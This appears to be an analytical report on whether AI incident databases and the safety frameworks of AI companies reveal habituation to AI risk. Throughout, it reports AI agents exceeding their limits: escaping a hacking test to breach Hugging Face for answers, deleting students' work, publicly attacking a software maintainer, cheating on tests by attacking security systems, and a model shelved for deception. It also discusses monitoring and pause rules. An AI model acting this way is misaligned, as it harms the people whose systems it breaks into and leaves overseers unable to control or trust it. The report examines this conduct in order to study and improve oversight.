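The AIID depends heavily on journalists, who would report the first chatbot to delete a company's data but probably not the five-hundredth. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm enters a database only if somebody detects it, recognizes AI as the cause, records it and reports it, and the database then includes it. New and dramatic harms are likely to get through all these stages, while slow, familiar ones often don't.

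A falling count can therefore be a symptom of habituation rather than a reason to worry less. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents in the first year, and 10 per cent of them get into the news. The next year there are 2,000, but editors have lost interest and only 3 per cent do. The recorded count falls from 100 to 60, the same 40 per cent fall as in the example at the start, although the actual number of incidents has doubled. Anyone who updates on the record will become less concerned because editors lost interest, even if they reason perfectly.

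Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that recorded cases of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while cases of malicious use, such as scams, had grown eightfold since 2022. Fewer people may have been spreading AI-generated falsehoods, or journalists may have stopped finding them newsworthy. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told Booth that growing media scrutiny explains part of the overall rise in incidents. He also warned against letting present harms become "part of the background noise".

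The AIID's own rules can have a similar effect. According to a note on its *Incident 1604*, editors treat a new incident as a "variant" and group it under the original if both have the same causes, harms and AI system. This keeps the database manageable, but a failure can happen repeatedly without adding to the incident count.

A researcher could look for habituation in the AIID by checking how many articles each incident attracts. Abraham and colleagues counted 565 reports on 75 self-driving car incidents, or 7.5 per incident, and 1,114 reports on 296 deepfake incidents, or 3.8 per incident. That difference doesn't show habituation, since a fatal crash is a bigger story than most fake videos. But if incidents of the same kind and severity drew eight articles each in 2023 and two in 2026, the press would have lost interest, and a fall in recorded incidents over those years would be weak evidence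 that fewer had occurred.

Sources that don't depend on news coverage would be a better check. In a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of organizations reporting AI incidents was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. Among the organizations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent. Habituation can affect survey answers too, though, if managers stop thinking of a common failure as an incident.

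Mandatory reporting should help in principle, but as of May 2026 only the European Union and California had rules in force that specifically require reports of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither requires the authorities to publish the reports. California's rules cover only the most serious events at a handful of companies, so the public may never see some of the most important reports.

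### Nearly 700 cases of misbehaviour

Researchers can avoid relying on news reports by collecting incidents from users' own posts. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts in which an AI model seemed to be *scheming* (covertly pursuing goals its users or developers didn't intend) or doing something related. They started with 3.4 million posts. A language model reduced these to 183,420 possible reports, and a stronger one scored each from 0 to 9. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents from between October 2025 and March 2026 that scored at least 5.

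The number rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, almost fivefold. Possible reports rose by a factor of only 1.7 and negative posts about AI by 1.3, so growing interest in the subject doesn't easily explain the whole increase. But the number of posts measures attention, not how much people used AI agents. If agent use grew fivefold over those months, each agent may have misbehaved as rarely as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use of agents, or more people posting good evidence, could partly explain the increase.

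It would be easy to mistake the scores for a severity scale. They actually measure how strong the evidence of scheming is:

| Score | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 516 | 152 | 29 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the incidents only just qualified. In the one that scored 8, an agent offered code to a widely used software project. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The post probably did less damage than another incident in the study, in which an agent deleted a system containing two and a half years of students' work.

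The study is fairly reassuring about severity. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents and describe most of the harm as limited, minor or easy to reverse, with a few moderately severe exceptions. Agents mostly worked with code and data, which people can often restore from a backup. Someone who read the headline about a fivefold rise and became calmer after reading the study would be updating on relevant evidence.

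They shouldn't become too calm, because more small incidents can also mean more chances of a large one. If every incident were a draw from the heavy-tailed distribution above, a month with 65 incidents would have a 7 per cent chance of including one with a severity of 500 or more. A month with 319 would have a 29 per cent chance, although the average incident would be no worse. This calculation assumes that large incidents come from the same source as small ones. We may learn little about an agent that could do serious harm on purpose by studying one that deletes the wrong folder because it misread an instruction.

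### One incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The AIID lists this as Incident 1604, a single entry with 12 reports attached. At 2025's rate of 362 incidents, it would add less than 0.3 per cent to the annual total.

The agents obtained solutions to the test they were taking. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they also reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some of the company's code. Hugging Face found no sign that it had shipped any software the agents had altered, though Dubach warns that the agents may have accessed more than anyone has found. The AIID's entry includes reports that the agents broke into accounts at other companies.

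It isn't clear that this was one incident. A report in the same entry puts the number of agents at 700, and there were several victims. A separate AIID entry from September covers 53 instances of OpenAI's agents posting ChatGPT users' images to outside sites. A database could reasonably count by cause, by agent or by victim, and the totals would be very different.

Measured by the harm it is known to have done, the incident was serious for Hugging Face and far from a catastrophe. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) raises the possibility that a similar breach could hit a bank or a hospital. To include this, somebody could estimate the harm to expect if the same failure happened again. Suppose the actual harm was 5 units, and a repeat would have a 2 per cent chance of causing 5,000:

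expected harm of a repeat = 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 5,000 = about 105

Almost all of that expected harm comes from an outcome that didn't happen, which people tend to ignore after a near miss. But the agents seem to have gone to Hugging Face because it had the answers to their test, and hospitals don't have those. If the chance were 0.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the expected harm would be only about 10. People who disagree about how alarming the incident was could start by debating this percentage. They should also apply the same method to less famous incidents, or they will overrate whichever one was in the news.

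Fortune also reports that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened. Hugging Face detected and contained the agents. In the earlier example of a company whose agents sometimes escape, the outcome that should raise the risk estimate most was an escape that the company's own monitors missed. The delay also casts doubt on any quiet period in OpenAI's earlier records, because OpenAI could only count the incidents it noticed.

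Outsiders' counts also depend on how hard people look. In September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who then searched for and kept finding more sites where agents had gathered. The number of known cases rose because people were searching, and it will stop rising if the volunteers lose interest, whatever the agents do.

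## Written records: alarm criteria set in advance and what became of them

A count of incidents can't show whether people still find them alarming. Written records of what people said beforehand would alarm them can help. After an AI agent escapes, someone can always find a reason why this escape doesn't matter, such as that the monitors caught it or that it did little damage. A person who wrote a year earlier that such an escape would alarm them didn't yet have a reason to explain it away, so others can compare what they said then with what they do now.

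Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of people who update sensibly act when their written criterion is met, and that 40 per cent of people who have got used to the danger also act, perhaps because ignoring the criterion would be embarrassing. If we start with a 50 per cent chance that someone updates sensibly, seeing them act should raise it to 69 per cent, and seeing them ignore their criterion should lower it to 14 per cent.

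An alarm criterion that is never met gives very little evidence about whether the person who set it has habituated. Someone who promises to start worrying once AI has killed a million people can keep that promise for decades without ever having to act on it.

### What a usable criterion contains

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that AI companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards aren't in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policy among the elements these policies share.

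A criterion is a useful test of habituation only if it has an observable trigger, a named judge, a stated action and a date. Without a clear trigger, people will argue about whether the event has happened. Without a judge, whoever wants to carry on will probably decide. If there is no stated action, a company can say it is alarmed and change nothing, and if the text has no date, readers can't tell whether someone rewrote it later. NASA's launch constraint failed because its judge, the man who could waive it, also ran the booster project.

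An individual could write: "If METR or a government institute reports before 2028 that a model has copied itself outside its developer's control, I will raise my estimate of catastrophe from 5 to at least 15 per cent and stop letting agents read my email. My sister will decide whether the report counts." The sister decides because the writer will have an interest in concluding that the report doesn't count.

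### How OpenAI's thresholds changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated dangerous capabilities as Low, Medium, High or Critical. A model was Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it could either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" or, given only a general goal, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

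OpenAI would rate each model with and without its safeguards. It promised to deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards was Medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that rating was High or lower. The safeguards had to be ready by the time the model reached the dangerous level. Independent auditors would check the evaluations, but OpenAI's leadership would make the decisions, and the board could overrule them.

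The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), changed a good deal of this in April 2025:

| Change | Direction | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| For Critical hacking ability, "all software projects" became "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stricter, since a model qualifies sooner | Thresholds should relate to underlying risks |
| Instead of rating models with safeguards, OpenAI judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Harder for outsiders to check | Safeguards can take many forms |
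| For Critical research ability, fully autonomous AI research became superhuman research or a sustained fivefold speed-up | Looser | Self-improvement is a distinct risk that needs its own tests |
| The ability to survive and copy itself moved to a list of topics for research | Looser, since it no longer has a threshold | The account of the danger wasn't mature enough |
| Persuasion left the framework | Looser | It doesn't fit the definition of severe harm |
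| OpenAI may reduce safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones | Looser | The rival may already have raised the risk |

The last change applies only if OpenAI judges that the reduction doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the reduction publicly, and remains more protective than the rival.

OpenAI changed the hacking threshold well before any model came near it. It first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, ten months after revising its framework. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the models' score on one hacking exercise rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November. For biology, the gap was only three months. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching High, and gave ChatGPT Agent that rating in July.

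OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus with stronger requirements. That description is fair for the hacking threshold but not for persuasion, which the revision removed. Goldman and Kahn (2025) made that removal the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, an objection that became important sixteen months later.

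### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The timing suggests that Anthropic changed the standard because the old one would soon have been hard to meet. But it also applied the level 3 safeguards before establishing that the model needed them, as a cautious company would.

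The third version of the policy, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. This loosened the policy after Anthropic's models had already reached level 3. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks.

When OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training that August, Anthropic said that its commitment to safety hadn't changed and that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It pointed to a 186-page risk report and said a pause was unnecessary as long as the measures in it held (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). This could be a correct use of a conditional rule, since a company with adequate safeguards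 has no reason to stop. But a company's own long report is weak evidence that its safeguards are adequate unless the company had said beforehand what would count as failing.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework began in May 2024 with a set of "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The February 2025 version tightened the framework by recommending a level of security for each. The September 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. The two companies define the harm differently, so both may have had good reasons. Still, it seems unlikely that evidence about persuasion forced both changes.

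### What OpenAI did at "Critical"

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a model became Critical for cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. It would also need safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk during development, even if it did not plan to release the model. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

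The first model to do so was Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
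| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. The UK's AI Security Institute later said that its own network tests supported the rating for this model and for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

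OpenAI acted before it was sure, although it had a commercial reason to wait for a firmer result. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company says it reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion the night before publishing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety.

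It is less clear whether OpenAI fully kept its written promise, because it never stopped all work on Astra. Some training and evaluation continued under the new controls. OpenAI could reply that it only had to halt until it had *specified* adequate controls, and that it had done so by 7 August. That reading makes the rule very weak, because a company can specify a standard quickly and take months to meet it. OpenAI did more than that reading required, since it kept a significant number of jobs paused until they met the new standard.

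The order of events is more worrying. In 2023 OpenAI promised that safeguards would be ready by the time a model became Critical. It described a hypothetical case in which staff forecast a Critical hacking rating six months ahead, and outside auditors approved the safeguards before training took the model to that level. In practice, OpenAI did not require monitoring whenever Astra used tools until the evidence arrived over "the past few days". The model that broke into Hugging Face in July wasn't being monitored either. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained this by saying the company had underestimated what that model could do.

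OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. In a test that used tricks to obtain forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but the framework had set no pass mark for either test. "Sufficiently minimize" needs a number because even a low failure rate adds up over repeated attempts. If each attempt to trick Astra had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, somebody who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of getting past its refusals at least once, though OpenAI's other defences might still stop the attack.

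Readers also cannot tell from the published record whether Astra would have passed the 2023 rule, which required a rating of Medium or lower once safeguards were in place. OpenAI abolished the Medium rating in 2025, saying it had played no part in decisions.

In 2023 OpenAI described Critical as "the maximal level of concern". By the end of November 2026 it had released two models with that rating. The sequence for Astra (a warning, a review, then a release) resembles Vaughan's account of the shuttle. But a careful organization might follow the same steps, and unlike NASA's managers, who issued waivers, OpenAI changed its safeguards before going ahead.

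The later Critical models will be a better test. OpenAI expects in its framework that most releases will reuse existing safeguards with few additions, which is sensible if the models are similar. It becomes dangerous if reviewers start asking whether a model is much riskier than Astra instead of whether its safeguards are good enough for what it can do, the same kind of mistake the shuttle's engineers made with the O-rings.

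### A shelved release and two pauses

The clearest case of a standard holding came a few weeks after Astra's release. OpenAI had planned to release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

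Giving up a release is expensive, and a company that had grown used to deceptive models would be less likely to do it. But the decision doesn't show that OpenAI was following a criterion written in advance. Its 2025 framework lists "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception among the claims that a company might make for a model's safety, but sets no limit on how much deception is too much. On 18 August OpenAI had announced that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A written principle therefore covered the case, but without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 missed a fixed target or the reviewers simply judged it not good enough.

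The training pauses also involved both preset criteria and judgment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results. The framework called for action on the test results, but it had no rule for an escape during testing, so the company had to use its judgment about the incident.

After that pause OpenAI adopted a rule that is much closer to a usable criterion. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule has a trigger, judges, an action and a deadline, and it rightly requires the teams to justify continuing. OpenAI is also spending money on this precaution, since it estimates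 that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The 30-minute rule called for pausing only the activity concerned, so the wider pause was again a matter of judgment, this time in the cautious direction. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

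OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, then set out safeguards for each stage from training to release. A Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), says that models are now trained without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The model's output stops within 35 seconds of an order to halt a research job.

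An automatic stop is harder to get used to than an alarm because it works even if nobody is alarmed, but people can still get used to restarting the job. A record of how often stops happen and how long each investigation takes would show whether the reviews were becoming a formality. If the average investigation shrank from two days to twenty minutes while the causes remained just as serious, that would be good evidence of habituation, unless the investigators had also acquired better tools.

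### Learning or moving the line

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework again. According to Constantin, the company thinks the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the models it is building. That could well be true, since nobody in 2023 had tested a model with Astra's abilities. OpenAI itself called its thresholds speculative, and some of them probably measure the wrong things.

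A company would also say this if a threshold had become inconvenient. A rule against developing Critical models requires no sacrifice until there is such a model, and then the people who want to continue have a strong reason to look for faults in the rule. They will probably find some real ones, so the faults alone don't show why the company looked for them.

Several observations can help to separate the two readings:

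| What to check | Favours learning | Favours moving the line |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The company criticized the old threshold before a model came near it | It found the fault when a model was about to cross |
| Strictness | Applied to the same models, the new rule stops about as many | The new rule lets through models that the old one would have stopped |
| The interim | The old rule applies until the new one is ready | The old rule lapses first |
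| The judge | An outside body decides whether a model passes | The people who want to release it decide |
| Several revisions together | Some tighten and some loosen | Nearly all loosen |

The second check is the most useful, and OpenAI's hacking threshold does well on it. Astra broke into a browser and an operating system, which is good evidence that it can attack many hardened systems, but not that it can attack *all* software. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI could therefore have argued that Astra hadn't met the first of the two conditions, though it might have met the second, which hardly changed. The revision made it harder for OpenAI to avoid a rating that later delayed its most important product, so making the rules convenient is unlikely to have been the company's only aim.

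The changes to the criteria for AI research and self-copying are harder to justify. A model that could do AI research on its own, but no better than human researchers, might have been rated Critical in 2023 but not in 2025. One that could survive and copy itself without using any of the other tracked abilities would have gone from Critical to having no rating. OpenAI may have been right that it didn't understand self-copying well enough to set a good threshold, but it could have kept the old threshold while it worked on a better one.

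In a 22 September note to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document that describes the model's tests and risks, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations. It also published Astra's results on the new versions. Other companies could copy this practice, since running an old model through a new test shows whether the test has become easier. If Astra had scored 80 on the old version and 95 on the new one, a later model's 90 on the new version would be a decline, but it would look like progress to anyone who had seen only the 80.

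The timing of the rewrite announced in August looks bad, because OpenAI had expected to finish updating the framework before any model became Critical. Its conduct in the interim looks better, since it kept applying the old definition, rated Astra Critical under it, and introduced measures that were mostly stricter. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) had also added a separate framework that explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. That could eventually bring in outside judges, but OpenAI itself decided to release Astra under the Preparedness Framework.

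### Limits based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that all the leading AI companies agree on limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, under which companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's reason for limiting even well-behaved AI, which is that something far beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control".

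A rule that made every company stop at the same point would remove competition as one of the main excuses for changing a threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes OpenAI's argument that a company which holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Anthropic had given much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text:

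perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word (or part of a word) that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Perplexity is attractive as a trigger because it is a number, it changes fairly smoothly, and nobody has to judge whether an incident was serious.

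Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could train its model by trial and error to carry out long tasks without changing how well it predicts text. The perplexity would stay the same while the model got better at, say, breaking into networks.

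A company could also cheat more directly by flattening its model's predictions. Suppose the model gives the right word a probability of 0.8, and flattening lowers this to 0.5. The perplexity for that word rises from 1.25 to 2, which makes the model look less advanced, but its answers can be just as good if the right word is still its first choice. An outside tester with full access to the model could probably detect this, so a perplexity limit would need such a tester even though it is a simple number.

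OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, which partly answers Kaplan. But the proposal has a larger gap, because it gives no value for the first threshold. OpenAI wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model, but it doesn't say what result would pass or who would decide. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh for a first draft, which other companies would have to negotiate anyway. But a company can't yet show good faith by keeping the rule, because the current draft gives it no way to break it.

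The limits are also meant to rise as confidence in safety grows. Confidence can grow because safeguards improve, or because people get used to running very capable models without a disaster. A limit that depends on confidence alone would rise in both cases. To keep habituation from raising the limit, the companies would have to agree beforehand on what evidence would justify an increase, such as monitors that catch 99 per cent of staged escapes in tests run by outsiders. They would also need to say what result would lower it again.
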